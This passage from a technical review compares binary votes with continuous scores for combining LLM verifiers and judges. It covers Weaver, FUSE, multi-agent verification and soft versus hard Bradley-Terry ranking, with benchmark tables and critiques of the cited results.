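| Normal, but a tenth of errors come from a distribution ten times as wide | 5.7 | 17 |

Under normal noise, binarising loses as much information as discarding over a third of the scores. It is far better than averaging when there are occasional wild errors, as in the last row. Its efficiency relative to averaging has no upper limit, but heavier tails don't always raise it. Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom has heavier tails than the Laplace distribution, yet binarising improves on averaging by less because the t distribution has a lower, rounder peak.

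The formula assumes a threshold at the centre of the noise. Under normal noise, moving the threshold one standard deviation away lowers the efficiency from 0.64 to 0.44, and moving it two away lowers it to 0.13. The formula also assumes many independent verifiers with the same noise, so it shows which factors matter but does not predict how any real set of verifiers will perform. Extreme errors are more limited in scores between 0 and 1 than in unbounded rewards, so voting helps more when the alternative is adding raw rewards.

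Researchers combining classifiers reached similar conclusions long before language models. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) found in *On Combining Classifiers* that adding the classifiers' probabilities worked better than the other rules they tried. In *Sum versus vote fusion in multiple classifier systems*, Kittler and Alkoot (2003) compared adding with voting for two classes and equally strong classifiers with independent errors. They proved that adding always does better if the errors are normally distributed, and found in simulations that voting can do better if the error distribution has heavy tails.

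Equal votes also work less well when some classifiers are weaker than others. In *Investigating The Fusion of Classifiers Designed Under Different Bayes Errors*, Alkoot and Kittler simulated pairs of classifiers that gave the right class the same average probability. Before noise, one pair gave it 0.7 and 0.7, and another gave it 0.5 and 0.9. Adding the probabilities worked equally well for both pairs, but voting was worse for the unequal one. Adding was unlikely to do worse here, because pairs with the same average also have the same sum. The stronger classifier in that simulation also had the wider margin, which we can't take for granted with real verifiers.

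### Weighting the votes

A system doesn't have to count every vote equally. What a vote is worth depends on the verifier's true positive rate (TPR) and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong candidates that it approves. If the verifiers' errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that a candidate is correct:

ln(π/(1 − π)) + Σ ln(TPR/FPR) + Σ ln((1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR)),

where π is the base rate, the first sum covers the verifiers that voted yes, and the second covers those that voted no. Changing one verifier's vote from no to yes therefore raises the log-odds by

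w = ln(TPR/FPR) − ln((1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR)).

When the same verifiers vote on every candidate in a list, only w affects the ranking.

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | Effect of a yes | Effect of a no | Weight w | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | +2.20 | −2.20 | 4.39 | 0.90 |
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.41 | −0.41 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Lenient | 0.99 | 0.80 | +0.21 | −3.00 | 3.21 | 0.60 |
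| Strict | 0.20 | 0.01 | +3.00 | −0.21 | 3.21 | 0.60 |
| Uninformative | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Outvoting the accurate verifier takes six weak ones. The lenient verifier should get four times the weight of the weak one, although their AUCs are almost equal. Its approval is very weak evidence that a candidate is correct, but it hardly ever rejects a correct candidate, so a rejection is strong evidence that the candidate is wrong. Weighting votes by AUC would give the lenient and weak verifiers almost the same weight.

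Such weights are sensitive to small estimation errors, however. If the lenient verifier's TPR is 0.97 instead of 0.99, its weight falls from 3.21 to 2.09. Telling these two rates apart takes many labelled correct candidates, because the verifier rejects so few of them.

Weights also reduce ties. Five equal votes can produce only six different totals, so among 100 candidates at least 17 must have the same total. Five votes with different weights can produce up to 32 totals.

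### Verifiers that share errors

The log-odds formula counts the same evidence repeatedly if verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose a system includes five copies of a verifier with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20. At a base rate of one half, five approvals give a probability of 0.999, although the true value is still 0.80. The copies can also distort the ranking. Each has a weight of 2.77, so together, with a weight of 13.9, they outvote a better verifier that has a TPR of 0.95, an FPR of 0.05 and a weight of 5.89, even though the better verifier should win. A plain average of scores has the same problem, because it also counts the copied verifier five times.

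Asking the same judge repeatedly has the same limitation. If each score has a variance of 1 and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of m scores is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m.

The first term is the error that all the scores share, and repetition does not reduce it. Three votes remove two thirds of the remaining variance and five remove four fifths. This fits the results of *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), in which the benefit of majority voting by a single judge levelled off after three to five votes.

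Combining different verifiers helps more than combining repeated scores from one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared the two approaches using 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answer, averaged over three benchmarks: MATH-500, GPQA and MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Source of scores | Reward models | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
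| Best single verifier, one score | 78.2% | 76.9% |
| Best single verifier, five prompts | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Five most accurate verifiers | 82.3% | 81.3% |

Rewording the prompt five times lowered accuracy slightly, while using five different models raised it by about 4 points. The researchers used the answer key to identify the best verifiers, so a real system would probably gain less.

### How Weaver combines 33 verifiers

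Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, uses 33 verifiers to score 100 answers per question and combines the scores by weighted voting. It processes the scores in four steps.

**Normalise.** Weaver rescales each verifier's scores with

s′ = (s − min)/(max − min),

so that they run from 0 to 1. This keeps their order but makes them depend on the extremes. If a reward model's scores run from −2 to 8, a reward of 5 becomes 0.70. If one answer gets 98, the same reward becomes 0.07. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe a sturdier version that maps the 5th percentile to 0 and the 95th to 1.

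**Binarise.** Every normalised score becomes a vote of 0 or 1.

Weaver filters out verifiers that vote almost the same way on everything, unless the base rate of correct answers justifies it. If between 20% and 80% of answers are correct, it keeps only verifiers that approve between 20% and 80% of them. If fewer than 20% are correct, it drops verifiers that approve more than 80%, and if more than 80% are correct, it drops those that approve fewer than 20%.

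**Estimate the weights.** Weaver needs each verifier's TPR and FPR but has almost no labels to measure them with, so it infers them from how often the verifiers agree. Let d = TPR − FPR for each verifier. If errors are independent, the covariance between the votes of verifiers i and j is

c_ij = π(1 − π) · d_i · d_j.

Two verifiers agree more often than chance only because both track correctness. With three verifiers, we can solve for each one:

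d₁² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / (π(1 − π) · c₂₃).

Suppose π is 0.5, the covariances are c₁₂ = 0.12, c₁₃ = 0.08 and c₂₃ = 0.06, and each verifier approves half of the answers. Then d₁ = 0.8, d₂ = 0.6 and d₃ = 0.4, so the first verifier has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. Weaver estimates these rates for all its verifiers at once by finding the values that best reproduce their votes and agreements. It takes the base rate from a few labelled questions, typically 5 to 10. It then picks the answer with the highest probability under the formula for weighted votes.

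The calculation can't distinguish a set of good verifiers from a set of equally bad ones, because reversing the sign of every d leaves all the covariances unchanged. Weaver therefore relies on the assumption that most of its verifiers are better than chance, which is one reason to filter them first.

Shared errors do more damage here than in a plain count, because they look like skill. If the first two verifiers in the example make some of the same mistakes, c₁₂ might rise from 0.12 to 0.16. Their estimates would then rise from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.92 and 0.69, giving them more weight, while the independent verifier's estimate would fall from 0.4 to 0.35, giving it less.

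Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only 0.03 between the scores of their larger set of verifiers, but that doesn't establish independence. Two verifiers with a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.2 and independent errors would have a correlation of 0.36 at a base rate of one half, because both track correctness. An average near zero suggests that many of the verifiers were weak, or that positive and negative correlations cancelled out.

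*Codifying the Judge* (2026) uses the recipe with a different kind of verifier, short programs written by a language model. Each program scores two responses. The system normalises the scores and turns their difference into a vote of −1, 0 or +1, and a similar model learns the programs' weights from the agreement among their votes.

### Where to put the thresholds

A threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning after normalisation, because the raw score it corresponds to depends on the verifier's most extreme scores. If 40 of 100 answers are correct, a lenient verifier might score 85 of the 100 above 0.5 and a strict one only 4. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the threshold.

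| Rule | Lenient verifier approves | Strict verifier approves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 85 | 4 |
| Class balance: approve the same share as the base rate | 40 | 40 |
| Top 15% of scores | 15 | 15 |

Class balance makes the number of wrong answers approved equal to the number of correct answers rejected. It requires an estimate of the base rate, which takes a few labels. The top-15% rule requires no labels, but it works better at some base rates than others. If only 5% of answers are correct, at least two thirds of the answers it approves are wrong. If 78% are correct, as for Llama 3.3 70B on MATH-500, it can approve at most 19% of the correct answers. Rejecting the rest may be acceptable when the system returns only one answer and different verifiers approve different correct answers.

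A single threshold for a whole benchmark can fail on individual questions. On GPQA, Llama 3.3 70B was right less than 10% of the time on 37% of the questions and more than 90% of the time on 21%. A verifier that recognises easy questions might approve nearly every answer to an easy question and none to a hard one, leaving the answers to each question tied.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a large benefit from using a few labels in place of a fixed threshold.

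| Labelled questions | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU, college subjects | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, fixed threshold of 0.5 | 88.1% | 52.0% | 92.4% | 83.5% | 79.0% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 87.0% | 83.9% |
| 5% | 92.4% | 72.7% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 87.3% |

The published averages for the last two rows are slightly higher, at 84.5% and 87.5%. Labelling more than 5% of the questions brought no further gain. Nearly two thirds of the improvement came from GPQA Diamond, so the average is weak evidence about easier benchmarks.

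The paper is also unclear about how it used the labels. According to the text, they set the thresholds, but according to this table's caption, they set the base-rate estimate while the threshold stayed at 0.5. Two other tables in the paper give different results. A fixed threshold of 0.5 already reaches 87.7% in one, and 1% of the labels is enough for 87.5% in the other. The experiment therefore supports using a few labelled questions somewhere in the process, but not any particular number of questions or threshold rule.

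Thresholds probably matter more for weaker models. Choosing a separate threshold for each reward model raised Weaver's average from 70.0% to 77.0% when models of about 8 billion parameters generated and verified the answers, but only from 87.7% to 89.0% with the larger models. These figures are upper limits because the researchers also grouped the questions by their true difficulty, which a working system wouldn't know.

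### Weaver against a plain average

Weaver's average accuracy on the four benchmarks is 87.7%, against 69.1% for a "naive ensemble" that averages scores. Taking the first answer gives 68.4%, and a perfect verifier would get 91.9%. Weaver's gain of nearly 19 points over the naive ensemble cannot be attributed to weighted votes alone, because the two methods also differ in their choice of verifiers, filtering and binarising. The naive ensemble averaged only the ten reward models ranked highest on a general leaderboard, and included no judges.

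The gap shrinks when both methods use a similar pool of verifiers. In the same paper's table on training a small model to imitate the ensembles, the naive ensemble averages 85.3% and Weaver 87.9%. In *FUSE*, which presents their own method of that name, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) later reran both methods on Weaver's data and on other questions. The plain average in their table uses every available verifier, and Weaver had labels for about 5% of the questions.

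| Questions | Random answer | Plain average | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver's four benchmarks, 70B model | 68.2% | 82.4% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Weaver's four benchmarks, 8B model | 47.2% | 65.7% | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| Mixture of five benchmarks, 70B model | 64.0% | 79.4% | 78.3% | 81.8% |
| Mixture of five benchmarks, 8B model | 40.2% | 63.0% | 60.1% | 64.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% |
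| Olympiad problems | 53.3% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 63.8% |

Weaver beat the plain average by about 3 points on its own benchmarks but lost to it on all the others. The mixture of subjects is hard for Weaver because a verifier may be accurate on mathematics and poor on science, so a single weight suits neither. On the olympiad problems, the nine verifiers were about equally good and their errors were nearly independent, so equal weights were nearly ideal and estimating different ones could only add noise. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, both the plain average and Weaver did slightly worse than picking at random.

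Even the remaining 3 points may not come from binarising, because Weaver also filters its verifiers. In an ablation, dropping verifiers that nearly always voted the same way raised the average from 79.4% to 85.2%. Again, almost all of the gain came from GPQA Diamond, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%. On the other three benchmarks, it rose by 0.4 to 1.3 points. A plain average over the same filtered verifiers would be a fairer baseline.

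The assumption that verifiers make independent errors is also a weak point. Lee and colleagues tested an older method that, like Weaver, makes this assumption and derives voting weights from agreement. It did worse than the plain average in 7 of 10 settings on Weaver's data. The older method used no labels, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Weaver, but it shows that theoretically optimal weights can be worse than equal ones when their assumptions fail.

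FUSE binarises the scores into votes only to estimate how reliable the verifiers are, and it ranks the answers with the original scores. For each question, it chooses the thresholds that make the votes look as independent as possible. It can check this without labels because, if errors are independent, the three-way covariance of verifiers i, j and k divided by the covariance of i and j depends only on k. Any variation in that ratio between pairs for the same k is therefore a sign of shared errors. FUSE then estimates each verifier's TPR and TNR, also without labels, uses them to compute a provisional probability that each answer is correct, and fits a weighted combination of the raw scores to those probabilities. It never did worse than the plain average in the table. Its advantage over Weaver may come from fitting each question separately as much as from keeping the raw scores.

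### Binary or continuous inputs

The cleanest evidence on binarising comes from experiments that change only the inputs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used labelled answers to train a logistic regression that learns a weight for each verifier, once with binary votes as inputs and once with continuous scores.

| Benchmark | Binary votes | Continuous scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 93.1% | 97.2% | 4.1 |
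| GPQA | 74.3% | 78.1% | 3.8 |
| MMLU, college subjects | 87.5% | 90.4% | 2.9 |
| MMLU Pro | 87.1% | 92.0% | 4.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 90.1% | 96.5% | 6.4 |

Continuous scores did best on every benchmark. With enough labels, a regression can reduce the weight of a verifier whose scores are erratic, so the combined score benefits from informative margins and is not affected much by uninformative ones.

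The researchers also trained the regression on labels from only 1% to 20% of the questions, using continuous scores and all three threshold rules. The accuracy of the chosen answers differed only modestly between these methods. Continuous scores could give a high AUC with enough training data, but binary votes did about as well and were more robust with little data. The top-15% rule did particularly well on GPQA, where correct answers were scarce.

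A plausible reason is that the regression has little independent evidence to learn 33 weights. One per cent of a benchmark may be only five questions, and although these provide 500 labelled answers, answers to the same question resemble one another. With continuous inputs, a few extreme scores can have a large effect on a weight, whereas a vote can only be 0 or 1. Learning weights from so few questions is risky in any case. With labels for 1% of the questions, logistic regression chose the right answer on 70.5% of MATH-500, while taking the first answer was right on 78.0%.

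The paper's main text makes the stronger claim that binarising gave the best selection accuracy of any calibration method. It cites an appendix as evidence, but that appendix is about improving the judges' prompts and doesn't compare calibration methods. The paper's results support binarising as a safeguard when there are few labels, but favour continuous scores when there are many.

Weaver also has to binarise scores because its method for estimating reliability without labels works on binary votes. FUSE binarises scores only while estimating the weights.

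### Adding up yes-or-no approvals

A simpler system can avoid thresholds by asking its verifiers for a yes or a no. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) did this in *Multi-Agent Verification* because they saw no straightforward way to add scores from differently trained reward models. Their verifiers are ordinary language models, each prompted to check one aspect of an answer, such as its logic, arithmetic or units. Some reply directly and others first work through the answer step by step. The system generates 16 answers and returns the one with the most approvals, counting every vote equally.

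Some useless votes do no harm when all votes count equally. In one example, three of the five verifiers found the mistake in a wrong solution, but a verifier that checked unit conversions approved it because the problem contained no units. That verifier would presumably approve every other solution to the problem too, which would add one to each total and leave the ranking unchanged.

Lifshitz and colleagues tested the method on answers from eight language models. They compared it with a majority vote among the answers and with choosing the answer that a single reward model scored highest. The table shows their results averaged over the eight models.

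| Benchmark | Most approvals | Majority vote | One reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 62.1% | 59.0% | 59.6% |
| MMLU Pro | 62.2% | 58.6% | 57.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.3% | 42.0% | 44.3% |
| HumanEval, programming | 73.3% | 68.0% | 73.4% |

Approvals beat the majority vote on all four benchmarks. They beat the reward model by 3 to 4 points on two of them and did as well as it on the other two, which had only 100 test questions each. The benefit was smaller for stronger models. With answers from GPT-4o on MATH, approvals did worse than both alternatives, scoring 76.3% against 77.3% for the majority vote and 80.7% for the reward model.

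This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of binary votes either, because it compares several language models with one reward model. A direct test would ask the same verifiers for probabilities and compare the average probability with the number of approvals. The verifiers also benefited from labels, because for each benchmark the researchers kept the set of verifiers that did best on 64 to 100 validation questions.

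Saad-Falcon and colleagues got weaker results when they tested the method with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. It averaged 71.6%, compared with 68.4% for taking the first answer and 72.2% for majority vote. They used Llama 3.3 70B for every verifier, whereas Lifshitz and colleagues had used two different language models. Verifiers built on one model are likely to share errors with each other and, in this case, with the model that wrote the answers. Having more candidates also makes ties more common, since the number of possible totals stays the same. Either difference could explain the weaker results, but they didn't test the two separately.

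### Votes from the answers themselves

When many candidates reach the same final answer, their agreement is another source of votes, and it can protect against a verifier's wild errors. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, in *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*, combine it with the average score from a single small verifier. They group N candidates by final answer and give each group of n candidates the score

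average verifier score − √(ln N/(n + 1)).

The penalty is large for answers with little support. Suppose 32 candidates include these three answers, and the remaining candidates give various other answers that score poorly.

| Answer | Candidates | Average score | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 16 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Q | 8 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| R | 1 | 0.95 | 1.32 | −0.37 |

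A majority vote selects P, the highest verifier score selects R, and the combined score selects Q. The three methods also disagreed on a geometry problem from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. The most common answer was 115 and the answer with the highest verifier score was 250, but the combined score selected the correct answer, 113.

Montgomery and colleagues tested the method on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 32 candidates per question.

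| Benchmark | Majority vote | Highest verifier score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.4% | 79.3% | 86.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.6% | 62.7% | 70.2% |
| LiveBench Math | 67.0% | 67.4% | 68.0% |
| GPQA | 63.5% | 65.1% | 66.2% |

On its own, the verifier was less accurate than a plain count on both AIME sets, but adding its scores to the count improved accuracy by more than 3 points. Its margins were informative on average, although the candidate with the highest margin was often wrong. The method keeps the scores continuous and averages them within each group to dampen extreme values. It works only when different candidates can share a final answer, so it suits mathematics and multiple-choice questions better than essays or programs.

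## Ranking from pairwise comparisons: wins and losses or probabilities

A judge can also compare candidates two at a time. It gives a probability p_ij that candidate i is better than candidate j, usually the probability of the token "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". A hard comparison records only a win or a loss, while a soft comparison keeps the probability. This is the same choice between votes and averages, with each pair of candidates treated as a separate verdict.

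### Correcting for the order of presentation

Many judges favour whichever candidate comes first. Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, found that Llama 2 7B gave the first text an average probability of 0.78, while Mistral 7B was nearly even at 0.51. The usual correction asks for each comparison in both orders. If p_ij is the probability that i is better when i comes first, the corrected probability is

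p′_ij = ½ [p_ij + (1 − p_ji)].

Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first, and gives B 0.60 when B comes first, which leaves 0.40 for A. The corrected probability that A is better is the average, ½(0.80 + 0.40) = 0.60, so A wins. If we recorded a winner for each order before combining them, A and B would have one win each.

Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders removes the position bias but also shrinks the margins of a strongly biased judge. Suppose the evidence favours A by log-odds of 1, a probability of 0.73, but the judge adds 4 to the log-odds of whichever candidate comes first. It then gives A 0.993 when A comes first and 0.047 when A comes second. The average is 0.52, which still favours A but by much less than 0.73 does.

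Liusie and colleagues also tried estimating the advantage of being listed first as a constant in log-odds, which takes one call per pair instead of two. For Llama 2 7B, the average probability given to the first option was 0.78, which corresponds to a constant of 1.27. For the same number of calls, using a constant worked about as well as asking in both orders, and often better when there were few comparisons.

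### From comparisons to strengths

The simplest way to rank N candidates is by average win probability:

w_i = (1/(N − 1)) Σ p′_ij, summed over all rivals j.

With hard comparisons, the equivalent is the share of comparisons that a candidate wins.

The Bradley-Terry model instead gives each candidate a strength s_i and predicts that i beats j with probability σ(s_i − s_j), where σ is the sigmoid. If y_ij is 1 when i wins and 0 when it loses, hard Bradley-Terry chooses the strengths that maximise the likelihood

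L_hard = Π σ(s_i − s_j)^y_ij · [1 − σ(s_i − s_j)]^(1 − y_ij),

with one factor for each comparison. Liusie and colleagues introduced a soft version for language-model judges, which replaces the outcome with the judge's probability:

L_soft = Π σ(s_i − s_j)^p′_ij · [1 − σ(s_i − s_j)]^(1 − p′_ij).

A comparison with p′ = 0.6 then counts as six tenths of a win for i and four tenths of a win for j. At the maximum, every candidate's predicted wins match its observed wins:

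Σ σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ p′_ij, with both sums over all rivals j.

When the judge has compared every pair, the stronger of any two candidates has the larger left side. Soft Bradley-Terry therefore ranks candidates by average win probability, and hard Bradley-Terry ranks them by number of wins. Fitting Bradley-Terry can change these rankings only if some comparisons are missing or some count more than others.

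### A three-candidate example

Suppose a judge compares A, B and C, and the corrected probabilities are 0.55 that A beats B, 0.55 that A beats C, and 0.99 that B beats C.

| Candidate | Wins | Average probability | Hard strength | Soft strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.55 | 1.51 | 0.97 |
| B | 1 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 1.48 |
| C | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

The hard fit ranks A first, while the soft fit ranks B first. Only differences between strengths matter, so the table sets C's strength to 0. A candidate that wins every comparison would otherwise have infinite strength in the hard fit, so Liusie and colleagues add a fraction of a win to each comparison. The table adds half a win to each side.

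The two fits disagree because no set of strengths can produce these three probabilities. If A and B are almost equal, A should beat C about as easily as B does. The closest soft fit gives A only a 37% chance of beating B, which contradicts the judge's verdict. As with votes and averages, the soft ranking is better only if the 0.99 reflects real evidence rather than overconfidence.

### Why consistent probabilities give the same order

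In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain when the disagreement can't arise. Suppose the probabilities follow the model exactly, so that p′_ij = σ(s_i − s_j) for every pair. Temperature scaling divides each log-odds by T, which gives

σ((s_i − s_j)/T).

The strengths s_i/T fit these new probabilities exactly, and dividing every strength by the same positive number doesn't change their order. With strengths of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the judge gives the stronger candidate a probability of 0.73 in each neighbouring pair and 0.88 when the first is compared with the last. At T = 2 these probabilities fall to 0.62 and 0.73, and the fitted strengths become 1, 0.5 and 0. As T approaches 0, every probability approaches 0 or 1, and the soft comparisons become hard ones. Both fits therefore give the same order, however overconfident the judge is.

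When the probabilities don't follow the model, the order can depend on the temperature. In the three-candidate example, A moves into first place if T is below about 0.29. Raising T, the usual remedy for overconfidence, leaves B in first place.

### Counting cycles

One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The cycle rate is the share of all sets of three candidates that form a cycle. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula that needs only the number of wins v_i for each candidate:

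number of cycles = N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 − Σ v_i(v_i − 1)/2.

If six candidates have 5, 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, the formula gives 20 − 19 = 1 cycle and a cycle rate of 0.05. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would have a rate of 0.25 on average. The maximum number of cycles is N(N² − 1)/24 for odd N and N(N² − 4)/24 for even N, so six candidates can have at most 8 cycles, a rate of 0.40.

A cycle is not always a reason to use hard comparisons. If A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6 and C beats A with 0.6, each candidate has one win, so the hard fit ties all three, while the soft fit ranks them A, C, B. The two fits can also disagree when there is no cycle, as in the earlier example. The cycle rate misses such cases because it only detects contradictions in which candidate wins, and the contradiction there is in the margins.

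A low cycle rate also doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. A judge that followed a new random order on every run would produce no cycles. Pokharel and colleagues tested three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ranking people for housing or emergency care. On all four datasets, Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs.

Some evaluations compare every system with one fixed baseline instead of comparing all pairs. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows that the resulting ranking can depend heavily on the choice of baseline, because judges' preferences contain cycles. It attributes the cycles to both position bias and the judge's reasoning.

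### Ranking with fewer comparisons

Liusie and colleagues developed soft Bradley-Terry mainly to reduce the number of comparisons needed, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. They tested it on SummEval, which has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. People scored the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table shows the average rank correlation with the human scores, where 100 means the same order, using either 48 or all 240 possible comparisons per article, counting each pair in both orders.

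| Judge | Hard, 48 | Soft, 48 | Hard, 240 | Soft, 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.4 | 26.8 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.1 | 37.7 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9 | 33.2 | 38.1 | 37.7 |
| FlanT5 3B | 36.6 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 |
| FlanT5 11B | 33.4 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.5 |

With 48 comparisons, soft Bradley-Terry did better than hard Bradley-Terry for all five judges, by 1.3 to 6.0 points. With all 240, the difference was at most 0.7 points, and Mistral did better with hard comparisons. Probabilities are most useful when each candidate has only a few comparisons, because binarising removes the difference between narrow and easy wins.

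Part of the saving comes from the Bradley-Terry model itself. When comparisons are missing, one candidate may have faced mostly strong rivals and another mostly weak ones. Bradley-Terry adjusts for this, unlike an average. For FlanT5 3B with 48 comparisons, the correlation rose from 34.1 with the share of wins to 36.6 with hard Bradley-Terry, and from 38.4 with average probability to 42.6 with soft Bradley-Terry. With all 240 comparisons, soft Bradley-Terry and average probability had identical correlations for every judge, as expected from the equation for the maximum.

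On collections of more than 500 texts, soft Bradley-Terry with five comparisons per text came within 0.8 points of its result with 50, while average probability lost 2.5 points from the same reduction in comparisons.

Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, found that the form of the model made little difference. Five versions had average correlations of 42.3 or 42.4 on SummEval when they used every comparison. Which pairs were compared mattered much more. Their best rule picks the pair whose current order is most likely to be wrong, given the estimated strengths and their uncertainty. For coherence, with a 3-billion-parameter FlanT5 judge, this rule needed about 20 comparisons to reach 90% of the full result, while an earlier rule that tries to reduce the overall uncertainty needed about 60. In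 many cases, the correlation later fell as the remaining comparisons were added. Fathullah and Gales attribute this to the judge's overconfidence, which a temperature adjustment did not fully correct.

### Hard against soft for single judges

Qian and colleagues compared hard and soft Bradley-Terry on every pair of candidates, using eight small open judges (3 to 9 billion parameters) that are all several generations old. The second dataset, Topical-Chat, has 60 dialogues with six possible responses each, and people scored the responses on four qualities. The table shows rank correlations with the human scores, averaged over the four qualities in each dataset.

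| Judge | SummEval, hard | SummEval, soft | Topical-Chat, hard | Topical-Chat, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.0 | 15.7 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.2 | 34.1 | 48.4 | 40.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.5 | 43.6 | 43.2 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.2 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.6 | 42.4 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 36.1 | 33.2 | 30.7 | 31.7 |
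| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0 | 50.4 | 63.7 | 59.4 |

Hard comparisons did better than soft ones for six of the eight judges on both SummEval and Topical-Chat, but not for the same six. Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek gained most from hard comparisons on SummEval, by 2.2 and 2.9 points, yet did better with soft ones on Topical-Chat. Several of the other differences are too small to mean much. On a third dataset, NovelEval, which ranks passages by relevance to a question, soft comparisons did better for five of the eight judges. That result covers only 7 of the 21 questions, because the researchers dropped those on which the judges' rankings barely correlated with the human labels.

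The cycle rate partly predicted whether hard or soft comparisons would work better. For coherence on SummEval, judges with more cycles generally gained more from hard comparisons. Mistral was an exception. It had a high cycle rate, but its correlation was 34.4 with soft comparisons and 32.5 with hard ones. On Topical-Chat, Mistral's coherence ranking was much better with hard comparisons, at 49.5 against 40.4. Qian and colleagues don't explain the exception. The cycle rate doesn't measure the size of each margin, so it can't show whether a judge's large margins are informative.

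Qian and colleagues report an average cycle rate of 0.44 for engagingness on Topical-Chat, but six candidates can't have a rate above 0.40 if each pair has only one winner. The figure probably comes from probabilities without the order correction, where candidate i can beat j in one order and lose to it in the other. The published formula counts cycles in both directions, so a judge that always chose the first response would have a rate of 2, and one that always chose the second, a rate of 0. The reported rates may therefore measure position bias as well as contradictory preferences.

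The average-probability baseline in the same study probably has a similar flaw. For all eight judges together, it scored 45.2 on SummEval, compared with 49.4 for soft Bradley-Terry. The most likely reason for the gap is that the published formula for the average uses uncorrected probabilities. Qian and colleagues instead credit Bradley-Terry for imposing a consistent overall ranking, but the judges compared every pair, so both methods should give the same order if they use the same probabilities.

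Soft comparisons may do less harm when the judge is stronger. Wang and colleagues, whose work on averaging a judge's ratings appeared earlier, also asked judges which of two responses was better, once in each order. On RewardBench, keeping the probabilities instead of only the verdicts raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 89.7% to 90.5% without written reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 68.9% to 74.2% with written reasoning. These tests concern single pairs, where keeping only the verdicts produces a tie if the judge contradicts itself between orders. They don't show what happens when contradictory margins are combined into one ranking.

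### Pooling judges and weighting them by reliability

When several judges compare the same candidates, soft Bradley-Terry gives each judge's probabilities equal influence. Qian and colleagues add a reliability parameter γ_k for each judge k, so that the model predicts a win for i with probability

σ(γ_k (s_i − s_j)).

(They write it as division by a parameter that is the inverse of γ_k.) A judge with γ_k near 0 gives probabilities near one half whatever the difference in strength. The method fits the parameters and the strengths together, without any human labels. When every judge has compared every pair, the resulting order is the same as ranking by

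Σ γ_k · w_i⁽ᵏ⁾, summed over the judges,

where w_i⁽ᵏ⁾ is candidate i's average win probability according to judge k. A judge with γ_k = 2 therefore has four times the influence of one with γ_k = 0.5.

The next table compares the pooled judges' rank correlations with those of the best single judge. The last column covers only engagingness, the Topical-Chat quality whose cycle rate averages 0.44.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | Engagingness |
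|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 47.3 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| Soft | 49.4 | 58.5 | 61.9 |
| Soft, temperature fitted for each judge | 50.2 | 58.4 | 63.9 |
| Hard, with reliability parameters | 48.3 | 60.2 | 67.4 |
| Soft, with reliability parameters | 50.5 | 59.9 | 63.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B alone, hard | 50.0 | 63.7 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B alone, soft | 50.4 | 59.4 | 69.2 |

Soft comparisons did better than hard ones for the pooled judges on both datasets, although most single judges did better with hard ones. Averaging over judges cancels some of their individual errors, which makes the averaged margins more trustworthy. The exception was engagingness, where the hard version with reliability parameters combined the judges best.

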